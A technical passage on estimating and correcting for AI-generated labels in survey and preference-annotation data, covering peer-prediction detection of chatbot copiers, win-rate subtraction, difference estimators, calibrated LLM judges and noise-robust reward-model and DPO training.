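Two detectors are more likely to make independent errors if they use different evidence, but they may then disagree a great deal. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared manual review with a commercial text detector from Scribbr on four surveys run through Prolific. Two researchers independently looked for answers that resembled each other too closely in structure and phrasing, then settled their disagreements. The detector scored each answer separately.

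The reviewers and the detector disagreed most in a survey of 128 software professionals. The reviewers considered nine answers suspicious. The detector rated 12 as certainly AI-generated, but the reviewers had suspected only three of those and accepted the other nine as genuine. In a survey of students about safe spaces, the reviewers suspected 41 of 133 answers, and the detector gave ten of those 41 a 0% chance of being AI-generated.

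An earlier study, *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2025), suggests closer agreement. The same detector gave a score of 100% to 38 of 49 answers that reviewers had already judged to be AI-generated, and 0% to seven. But this comparison left out the answers that reviewers had accepted, so it could not reveal the kind of disagreement found among the professionals.

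None of this shows which method is right. The nine disputed answers may be AI text that the reviewers missed or human text that the detector wrongly flagged. The Hui-Walter design is meant for this situation, and the share of suspicious answers varies between the surveys, from 7% to 31%. However, the published counts for the survey on student cheating are inconsistent, because the two categories of accepted answers total 122, although the reviewers accepted only 116.

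The detector also could not score short answers, including 78 that the reviewers accepted in the safe-spaces survey. Annotators' comments on preference labels may well be just as short.

### Scoring agreement beyond the machine's answer

Zhang and colleagues, who objected to using text detectors on multiple-choice labels, propose a method that needs only the labels. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by how well their answers predict those of other workers. Ordinary peer prediction rewards people who copy the same chatbot, because they predict each other very well. The remedy is to count only agreement that the chatbot's answer cannot explain:

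1. The owner runs an AI model on the same questions, or on some of them, to obtain reference machine labels.
2. The owner sorts the questions by reference label. For a choice between two answers, this gives a group where the model chose A and a group where it chose B.
3. Within a group, the owner picks a question that the worker answered and a random colleague who also answered it. The worker gains a point if the two agree.
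4. The owner picks another question from the same group that the colleague answered. The worker loses a point if their answer to the first question matches the colleague's answer to the second.
5. The owner repeats this over many questions and averages the results, weighting each group by its size.

When questions have more than two possible answers, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than chance predicts given the reference label.

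The penalty in step 4 is what makes copying unprofitable. In the group where the reference label is A, two people who copy that model both answer A every time. They agree on the same question and just as often on different ones, so the gains and losses cancel. Honest workers react to the particular question, so they agree more often when they answer the same one. With the accuracies from the copying example, and a chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same question, the expected scores are:

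| Pair of workers | Ignoring the reference labels | Using the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| An honest worker and a copier | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Real chatbots vary their answers from one run to the next, and the owner may not have the model the workers used. Zhang and colleagues therefore state two versions of the assumption the method needs.

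The strong version requires the reference labels to capture nearly all the information that the workers' chatbots contribute. Once the reference label is known, a copied label should add almost no information about the right answer. Once the right answer is also known, the copied label should add almost no information about the answer from another copier's chatbot. Honesty is then the best strategy, within a small margin, even against workers who form their own view and blend it with the chatbot's.

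The weak version requires only that, given the reference label, two honest workers' answers be more strongly correlated than two copied answers, or than one copied and one honest answer. This is enough if workers either judge a question themselves or copy or guess without first forming a view.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on two collections of human labels, with five AI models. The strong version failed because two answers from the same model remained correlated even after conditioning on a third answer from that model. When the reference labels came from the same model as the copied ones, the weak version held in every case except GPT-4 on preference labels. Given a GPT-4 reference label, two further GPT-4 answers had a dependence score of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people.

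### The test with simulated cheaters

The preference data consist of 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers, which Prolific workers rated on a five-point scale. Two ordinary annotators and two experts judged each comparison, and each person judged about 180. The other dataset contains 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic.

Nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of workers became copiers, who gave an AI model's answer to every question. Up to another 20% answered at random, and up to 20% more gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. The researchers then calculated the AUC for each method, here the chance that it ranks an honest worker above a cheater. These are the averages for the preference data:

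| Model that the copiers used | Zhang and colleagues' method | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The new method was much better than Dawid-Skene at detecting workers who copied GPT-4, but Dawid-Skene equaled or beat it with the other four models. This is probably because the weaker models often disagreed with people, so anyone copying them looked like a poor annotator. GPT-4 agreed with people too closely for its copiers to stand out in this way. Before any conditioning, its labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. In the GPT-4 trials, the 10th percentile of AUC was 0.77 for the new method and 0.41 for Dawid-Skene, which means that in its worst tenth of trials Dawid-Skene tended to rank cheaters above honest workers. On the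 social media comments, the new method beat Dawid-Skene with all five models.

The new method's largest lead over Dawid-Skene comes from the one case where the weak assumption failed. This is plausibly because copiers were at most a fifth of the workers, so the method mostly compared them with people who weren't copying the same model. The assumption failed when two copiers were compared with each other, which would matter more if copying were common. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate AI models, also warns that peer prediction may fail when most participants are deceptive.

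If the owner doesn't know which chatbot the workers used, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with reference labels from each likely model and keeping the lowest result. When they tested this with copiers who chose between two models, both of which the owner had, it remained the most robust of the methods they compared. They also found that reference labels for half the questions were usually enough to beat the version without reference labels.

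### From a ranking of workers to a contamination rate

The method ranks workers but does not estimate π. An owner could flag everyone below a chosen score and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula, but would again need known cases to measure the cutoff's sensitivity and specificity. If honest workers' and cheaters' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 would correspond to a J of about 0.54 at the best cutoff, almost the same as the invented detector's 0.55.

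Ranking also works only if some workers use AI more than others. If every annotator in the invented data set used AI for a random 30% of their labels, all of them would have about the same expected score and none would stand out. Their average score would still fall. With the figures from the copying example, two labels contribute to the score only if both are human, so the average would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.07. An owner who knew that honest annotators score 0.15 could calculate π from this average, but would have to get the 0.15 from supervised annotators doing the same kind of task.

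Treating the original workers as honest also makes the AUC hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these workers may have been cheating already. A method that correctly gave such a worker a low score would get a lower AUC as a result.

The five AI models are old, and three were small even when new. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the agreement between newer models and human coders closely tracks the agreement among the coders, while crowdworkers agree with the coders less. This could make copiers even harder to spot with Dawid-Skene, but it also leaves less for the new method to measure. In the copying example, two honest workers score 0.15 when the chatbot is right 70% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, their score would fall to 0.03, and telling them apart from copiers would take far more questions. There seems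 to be no independent test of the new method on current models or on workers known to have used AI.

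## Correcting evaluation scores

An owner who has estimated π can correct a win rate by subtracting the machine-generated votes from the total. Without an estimate, the owner can pay supervised annotators to rejudge some of the comparisons. Subtraction is far more precise, but it depends on several assumptions about how annotators used AI, almost all of which rejudging avoids.

### How machine-made labels change a score

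A contaminated win rate is a weighted average of the human and machine win rates:

p = (1 − π)θ_H + πθ_M

Here p is the observed win rate, θ_H is how often people prefer model A, and θ_M is how often the annotators' chatbot picks it. In the invented data set, p = 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.556.

Because θ_M depends on which models the chatbot is comparing, contamination can also change a ranking. Suppose a third model, C, goes through the same test against B. People prefer C to B 54% of the time and the chatbot prefers it 50% of the time, so C's observed win rate is 52.8%. People prefer C to B more often than they prefer A to B, but A's observed win rate is 2.8 points higher than C's.

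Agreement scores change in the same way. Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, and check the judge by counting how often it agrees with human labels. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 65% of comparisons and with the annotators' chatbot on 90%, perhaps because the two models are closely related. If π is 30%, its measured agreement is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 90%, or 72.5%. A less closely related judge that agrees with people on 68% of comparisons and with the chatbot on 70% would score 68.6%, so the developer would choose the first judge even though it agrees with people less often.

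This kind of inflation raised GPT-4's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79 in Schroeder and colleagues' tagging experiment. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Neither model's tags had changed. GPT-4's score rose for 19 of the 20 tags, and for the health education tag it went from 0.20 to 0.76.

Contamination by one model's labels can also inflate another model's score. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's tags and 0.44 against tags from unassisted people, so if some workers had secretly copied GPT-4, Llama's score would probably have risen too.

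The suggestions also changed what an analyst would have concluded about the conversations. Unassisted workers applied the tag for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 of 200 excerpts, and workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions also increased agreement among the workers, so an owner who took high agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the assisted labels. All five annotators applied only 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, but 38% when the interface highlighted those tags in advance.

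All of these workers saw suggestions, so the inflation should be smaller in a data set where 30% of labels are machine-made. The task was also very subjective, which made the workers easier to influence.

### Subtracting the machine's votes

Solving the equation for the human win rate gives

θ_H = (p − πθ_M) / (1 − π) = (0.556 − 0.192) / 0.7 = 0.52.

The chatbot cast 1,920 of the 5,560 votes for A. Subtracting these leaves 3,640 votes for A among the 7,000 human labels. As with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the owner does not need to know which votes the chatbot cast.

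The observed win rate comes from the data, and π comes from a detector. To find θ_M, the owner runs the chatbot on the same comparisons and counts how often it picks A. These reference machine labels cost little, so the owner can usually get one for every comparison. The owner should give the chatbot the answers in the same order the annotators saw them, since the order can affect a language model's choice.

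The same formula corrects an agreement score. The owner finds that the judge agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time, so the corrected score is (0.725 − 0.3 × 0.9) / 0.7, or 65%.

Suppose that the estimate of π comes from 200 known machine-made labels and 400 known human ones, as before. The three inputs then contribute to the uncertainty as follows, in percentage points:

| Input | Its standard error | Effect on the corrected win rate |
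|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| π | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Machine win rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Together they give a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for 10,000 uncontaminated labels.

The large uncertainty about π has little effect on the corrected win rate because the formula multiplies it by (θ_M − θ_H) / (1 − π), which is only 0.17. Estimating π at 25% would give a corrected win rate of 52.8%, and estimating it at 35% would give 51.1%. Both are much closer to 52% than the raw 55.6% is.

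An error in θ_M is more serious, because the owner may have run the wrong chatbot. Suppose the reference model prefers A 55% of the time, but the model annotators used prefers it 64% of the time. The corrected win rate is then 55.9%, slightly less accurate than the uncorrected rate. If the reference model prefers A 70% of the time, the corrected rate is 49.4%, which puts B ahead. The formula multiplies an error in θ_M by π / (1 − π), or 0.43 here. If π were 84%, the share of Mechanical Turk participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI, the multiplier would be more than five.

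### A version without reference labels

The detector's flags can replace the reference labels if the detector flags votes for A and votes for B equally often. In the invented data set it flags 1,334 of the 5,560 votes for A. It also catches 60% of machine-made labels, so multiplying all the votes for A by 0.6 and subtracting the flagged ones cancels the machine's votes:

0.6 × 5,560 − 1,334 = 2,002

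The owner multiplies each human vote by 0.6 and subtracts its 5% chance of a false alarm, so each one still counts for 0.55. The same calculation for all 10,000 labels gives 0.6 × 10,000 − 2,150 = 3,850. The human win rate is 2,002 / 3,850, or 52%.

This calculation uses only one error rate, the sensitivity. If the owner measures it on 200 planted labels, the standard error is again about 0.8 points. However, planted labels can easily give the wrong sensitivity. An owner who planted only the easily detected kind would measure a sensitivity of 90% and get a corrected win rate of 53.6%.

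The method also rules out some detectors. A detector that measures how closely an annotator's choices match a chatbot's will flag votes for A more often than votes for B, because the chatbot picks A more often. Detectors that use keystroke logs are less likely to have this problem.

### What the subtraction assumes

The standard error of 0.8 points covers only sampling error. The subtraction with reference labels also requires the following:

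- The estimate of π is right for this data set and uses the same definition of AI use as θ_M.
- The reference labels favor A as often as the annotators' machine-made labels do.
- Annotators used AI at random with respect to the comparisons, and not mainly on the hard ones, for example.
- The annotators who used AI would otherwise have preferred A as often as the rest.
- Annotators copied the chatbot's choice and did not merely take it into account.

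If the fourth assumption is false, the formula still recovers the win rate among the 7,000 human labels, but not the target. Suppose the annotators who used AI would otherwise have clicked at random. The target win rate for the whole data set would then be 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 50% = 51.4%, but the formula would still give 52%.

AI-assisted judgment causes a larger error. If annotators sometimes overruled the chatbot, their assisted labels might favor A 58% of the time, and the observed win rate would be 53.8%. An owner who treated those labels as copies of the chatbot's answers would correct for a machine win rate of 64% and get 49.4%. The correction would turn a small lead for A into a small lead for B, and the owner would see nothing unusual in the totals.

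### Judging a random subsample again

An owner who doubts these assumptions can measure the error of the recorded labels directly:

1. The owner draws 400 of the 10,000 comparisons at random.
2. Supervised annotators from the same pool judge them again without AI.
3. The owner compares the two sets of labels on those 400 comparisons. On average, the recorded labels favor A in about 222 of them and the new ones in 208, a difference of 3.5 points.
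4. The owner subtracts this difference from the win rate in the full data set, which gives 55.6% − 3.5%, or 52.1%.

Statisticians call this a difference estimator. It doesn't require a detector, a value for π or a guess about which chatbot the annotators used, and it works even if they used AI mostly on hard comparisons.

When the recorded labels are known to come from an AI model, the method is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. Each additional AI-judged example then reduces the variance without adding bias, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out.

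A related method, design-based supervised learning, also handles samples in which some comparisons were more likely to be selected than others. It first predicts the human label for every comparison. For each comparison that people have judged again, it then adds the human label minus the prediction, weighted by the number of comparisons it represents, as in a two-phase design. The average over all comparisons is unbiased however bad the predictions are.

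*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced this method and tested it on 18 text classification tasks in social science. Its estimates had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists free software for both methods in R and Python.

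The owner could also divide the comparisons into groups and sample from each. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated this for exam questions in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when the checks were proportional to group size, and 4.6 when every group got the same number. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping reduced the error slightly with proportional checks but increased it considerably with equal numbers. Grouping by the detector's flags would help even less with the invented win rate, because people prefer A equally often in both groups.

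The new judgments all have to come from humans. If 10% of them were machine-made, the estimate would be 53.2%, not 52%. If 30% were, the two sets of labels would have the same win rate, and the estimate would stay at 55.6%. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* likewise notes that its method can be sensitive to errors in the gold-standard labels.

For the same reason, an AI model should not draft the new labels. Fang and colleagues mention several ways to get gold-standard labels, including saving time by having a strong language model draft them for people to verify. But in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who reviewed a model's suggestions mostly accepted them. Labels made this way would share much of the bias that the owner wants to measure.

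### How much precision the assumptions buy

The difference estimator is much less precise than the subtraction when people disagree with each other. Suppose two people who judge the same comparison agree 65% of the time, and that the recorded labels agree with the new ones equally often. The owner then has these choices:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Subtract the machine's votes | 0.8 points |
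| Use only the 400 new labels | 2.5 points |
| Difference estimator | 3.0 points |
| Tuned difference estimator | 2.4 points |

The simple difference estimator is less precise than the 400 new labels alone. It adds the average difference between the new and recorded labels, which disagree 35% of the time, and this difference varies more from sample to sample than the new labels do. As a rule of thumb for a win rate near 50%, using the recorded labels this way helps only if they agree with the new ones more than about 75% of the time.

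The tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids the loss by giving the recorded labels less weight:

estimate = win rate in the new labels + λ × (p − recorded win rate in the same sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary difference estimator, and setting it to 0 leaves out the recorded labels. The best value depends on how strongly the two sets of labels are correlated. Here the correlation is only 0.30, so the best λ is about 0.3. The variance then falls by roughly the square of the correlation, or 9%, which reduces the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points.

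Matching the subtraction's precision of 0.8 points with this estimator would take about 3,700 new judgments. The subtraction can be this precise because it uses only totals. As long as the human and machine win rates are right, disagreement between two people on a particular comparison doesn't affect the result.

With 400 new labels, the tuned estimator's 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 57%, which includes the contaminated score of 55.6%. The interval from 600 new judgments alone also included that score. Subtraction gives a narrower interval, about 50.4% to 53.6%, but it is trustworthy only if the assumptions hold.

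When contamination is low, using the new labels to correct the win rate can make it less accurate. If π were 9%, the raw win rate would be off by 1.1 points, while the tuned estimator would still have a standard error of about 2.4 points.

### What carries over from AI judges

Most research on correcting labels in AI evaluation concerns AI judges. Researchers know that a judge's labels are machine-made, so they only need to estimate how those labels differ from human ones. Difference estimators can be applied unchanged to data with undetected machine labels, because they do not use information about who or what produced each label. Subtracting the machine labels' contribution has no counterpart in the research on AI judges, because a judge's labels contain no human share to recover.

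Researchers can also apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the judge's preferences. Sensitivity is then the chance that the judge prefers A when a person does, and specificity is the chance that it prefers B when a person does. Lee and colleagues tested this approach on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4.1-mini judged six models' answers and a tenth of the human votes served as the calibration set. The correction removed nearly all the bias in the win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the same two error rates on a small human-labeled set and uses them to build a significance test that controls the false positive rate.

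Lee and colleagues then asked whether the human labels would have been more useful on their own. At a win rate of 50%, the most favorable case, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must agree with people at least 85% of the time before calibrating it works better than averaging the human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

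Choi and colleagues reached a similar result on exam questions with known answers. They had eight models check each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of model and judge. Calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly for only six of the 56 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparison favored the judges because it assumed unlimited free verdicts and the best possible choice of calibration labels.

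Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would still have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of these questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples with a randomly chosen calibration set, tuned difference estimators are more precise than simple ones, and simple ones more precise than Rogan-Gladen. Their formulas give these standard errors for the invented win rate with 400 new labels, treating the recorded labels as the judge:

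| Agreement with new labels | New labels only | Tuned difference | Simple difference | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

For most matters of taste, Rogan-Gladen is a poor way to correct the preferences themselves, even if it works well for estimating π. At 65% agreement, Youden's J for the recorded labels is only about 0.3, because honest disagreement between people counts as error in the calculation.

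Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models and used two AI judges to predict the votes. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned estimator, 35 to 44 for the simple version, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

Each calibration set contained only 41 to 49 human votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than those from the best correction. According to the proof, tuning should never hurt in large samples, but the owner has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Choi and colleagues cite other studies in which estimating such weights from few labels added substantial uncertainty.

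### Reusing a calibration

Rogan-Gladen can stay accurate when the true win rate changes after calibration, just as it can when π changes, but difference estimators cannot. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With such a judge, a difference estimator calibrated on data with a true rate of 75% gives 60% for new data with a true rate of 50%. This error matters only if the owner reuses old labels instead of drawing new ones at random from the data set being corrected.

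Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that reusing a Rogan-Gladen calibration across models can also give badly wrong results. Reuse is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of correct answers from both. It also accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's, which may sound more convincing. The raw scores are 55% and 65%. An evaluator who calibrates on the first model and applies the result to both will get 50% and 70%, which increases the second model's false lead from 10 points to 20.

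The multiplier is 1/J, where J is the judge's Youden's J on the calibration data, so the error grows as the judge gets worse.

Fiedler found this in real data too. Two AI judges marked biology answers from MMLU-Pro by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the estimates of its lead varied widely:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
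| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned difference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With a shared calibration, both estimates had the wrong sign and their 95% intervals excluded zero. An evaluator would have confidently picked the wrong winner, by a larger margin than with no correction. Separate Rogan-Gladen calibrations avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were at least about 100 points wide. The tuned difference estimator got the sign right but overstated the lead.

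The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. Doing so would have clearly warned readers in biology, but not in mathematics. There, the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared calibration gave Qwen a 6 to 9 point lead when the two models were practically tied.

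An owner who subtracts machine votes can make the same mistake by using one θ_M for several comparisons. In the earlier example, people prefer model C to B 54% of the time, and the chatbot prefers C 50% of the time. Correcting C's observed 52.8% win rate with the chatbot's 50% gives the right answer, 54%. If the owner reuses the 64% measured for A, C's corrected win rate is 48%. A then appears to lead C by four points, although C actually leads A by two. Collecting separate reference labels for every pair of models prevents this and costs little.

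Sharing one estimate of π is less risky, because an error of five percentage points in π changes A's win rate by less than one percentage point. The same error would matter more if people and the chatbot disagreed strongly about a pair of models.

### When human labels alone do best

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that the full set of human labels supported.

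Without statistical correction, the analyses had a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%, although the significance threshold was meant to limit it to 5%. Replacing some machine labels with human ones did not solve the problem. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%.

Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also reduced false positives. Confidence-driven inference brought them down to 5% with 100 human labels. But both methods missed real effects more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that included machine labels. Its overall error rate was about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for uncorrected machine labels. When researchers had very few human labels, adding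 labels from a strong model did reduce the overall error rate.

Baumann and colleagues used mostly machine labels, so their 30% to 38% is not a forecast for contaminated preference data. The risk in any data set depends on its size and on how far the machine's preferences differ from people's. If people in the invented data set liked A and B equally and the chatbot preferred A 62% of the time, the observed win rate would be 53.6%. That is about seven standard errors from a tie, so an owner who ignored the contamination would almost certainly declare A the winner.

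The advantage of using only human labels is more likely to carry over, because it is consistent with the Chatbot Arena results and the calculation for 400 new labels. For preferences on which people often disagree, an owner who has paid for clean labels loses little by discarding the contaminated ones, unless the assumptions behind the subtraction are credible. However, precise estimates are then expensive, because a 95% interval of 52% plus or minus two points requires about 2,400 clean labels.

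## Correcting a reward model

A win rate is a single number, but a reward model uses the features of winning and losing answers to learn to predict people's preferences on questions no annotator has seen. The correction therefore has to work for each feature separately. For example, if the annotators' chatbot favors long answers more than people do, the reward model will score long answers too highly, and a language model trained on those scores will write longer answers.

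### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In a reward model, a neural network reads the question and an answer and outputs r. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss:

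loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so labels that contradict the network affect it most. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the labels determine only score differences, because adding the same amount to every answer's score for a question leaves the probabilities unchanged.

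With contaminated labels, the network learns the score difference that fits the mixture of human and machine choices. If every comparison in the invented data set had the same score difference, the human win rate of 52% would correspond to a difference of 0.08 and the observed rate of 55.6% to 0.22, so the reward model would overstate A's lead almost threefold.

### What random swaps do

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set with 160,800 training comparisons. Before training, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the comparisons. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers, on unswapped test data. Swapping 16% of the comparisons halved the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's margin halved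 at 33%.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, changed little. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If people prefer A 60% of the time, swapping a random 10% of labels lowers the observed share to 58%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 54%. A is still ahead, so accuracy need not fall, but the score difference shrinks. For a close pair, swapping 25% of labels would halve the difference even with unlimited data. Swapping does harm because the same number of noisy labels then contains less signal. The smaller difference is harmless by itself, since halving every score leaves their order unchanged. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs,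 although some of these reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

Swaps on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa's ranking reversed on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed 23%, and swapping a random 30% reversed 20%.

Wu also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The reward models chose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, and a clean reward model, trained without swapped labels, scored their choices. Selecting with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained with 50% of labels swapped barely raised it. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as N grew, which would have looked like progress to a developer watching them. The comparison favors the clean model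 because a clean model also did the grading.

Swapped labels differ from machine-made ones because a swap reverses a person's choice regardless of what the answers contain, whereas a chatbot often makes the same choice the person would have. In the invented data set, 30% contamination could make as few as 3.6% of the labels wrong. But a chatbot's errors are systematic, so more data will not average them out. Wu's accuracy figures are also of limited use here, because an owner's test labels are normally as contaminated as the training labels, and a reward model that imitates the chatbot will score better on them. The result for close pairs may be the most relevant, since annotators may be most tempted to ask a chatbot about those, although swapping every close pair makes more labels wrong than a chatbot is likely to.

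### Corrections for random flips

Statisticians had a remedy for random flips long before reward models. In 1988 Copas proposed a model for binary data in which a small number of responses are misrecorded. If ε is the chance that a label is reversed, the chance of recording a preference for A is

(1 − ε)σ(r_A − r_B) + ε(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)).

The owner fits the scores by maximizing this probability over the recorded labels. No label can have a probability below ε, so with ε at 10% the loss from a single label never exceeds 2.3. A few absurd labels therefore can't change the scores much.

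A later approach, from research on learning with noisy labels, corrects the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted it to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score of an answer is based on how much more likely the model is to write it than before training. The corrected loss is

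[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate ε of 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss on the true labels. The same correction works for a reward model. It increases the error by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is the 1/J of the Rogan-Gladen estimator for a test with equal false positive and false negative rates.

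Both methods need ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume ε is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice, which is risky if the held-out labels are contaminated too. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) notes that such likelihood methods are sensitive to a wrong model of the errors. One could estimate separate error rates for different kinds of comparison, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that this approach can be brittle for reward models.

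Correcting with a single flip rate also can't change which answer scores higher. If ε is below one half, the corrected share is above 50% whenever the observed share is, so with enough data the correction only enlarges the score differences. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports simulations that illustrate this. Under random flips, the robust loss reduced the relative error of the estimated preferences from 0.63 to 0.41. The error in their direction, which depends on the features' relative weights, stayed at 0.38.

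### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, gives every comparison a separate weight, w, between 0 and 1. If p is the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the recorded choice, the method sets the probability of the recorded label to

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

A weight of 1 means that the label is fully trusted, 0.5 means that it carries no information, and 0 means that training should reverse it. The algorithm first runs ordinary DPO. It then lowers the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, retrains with the new weights and repeats. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

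Even if the true score difference is known, no test can always tell whether a single label is genuine or reversed. Luo and colleagues show that when the two are equally likely, the best possible test errs 27% of the time for a difference of 1 and 5% of the time for a difference of 3. Reversed labels on close pairs therefore can't be identified reliably, and Wu found that these do the most damage.

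In their main experiment, they flipped random labels among 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public data set, and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A separate reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The win rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Reliability weights |
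|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | not tested | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 55.1 |

The new method beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, even when 30% of the new method's labels were flipped. Finding the flipped labels can't be the main reason, because the method lowered the weights of only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Another method, PLC-DPO, had almost the same average win rate (54.0 compared with 54.1), although it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so they probably improve training in some more general way.

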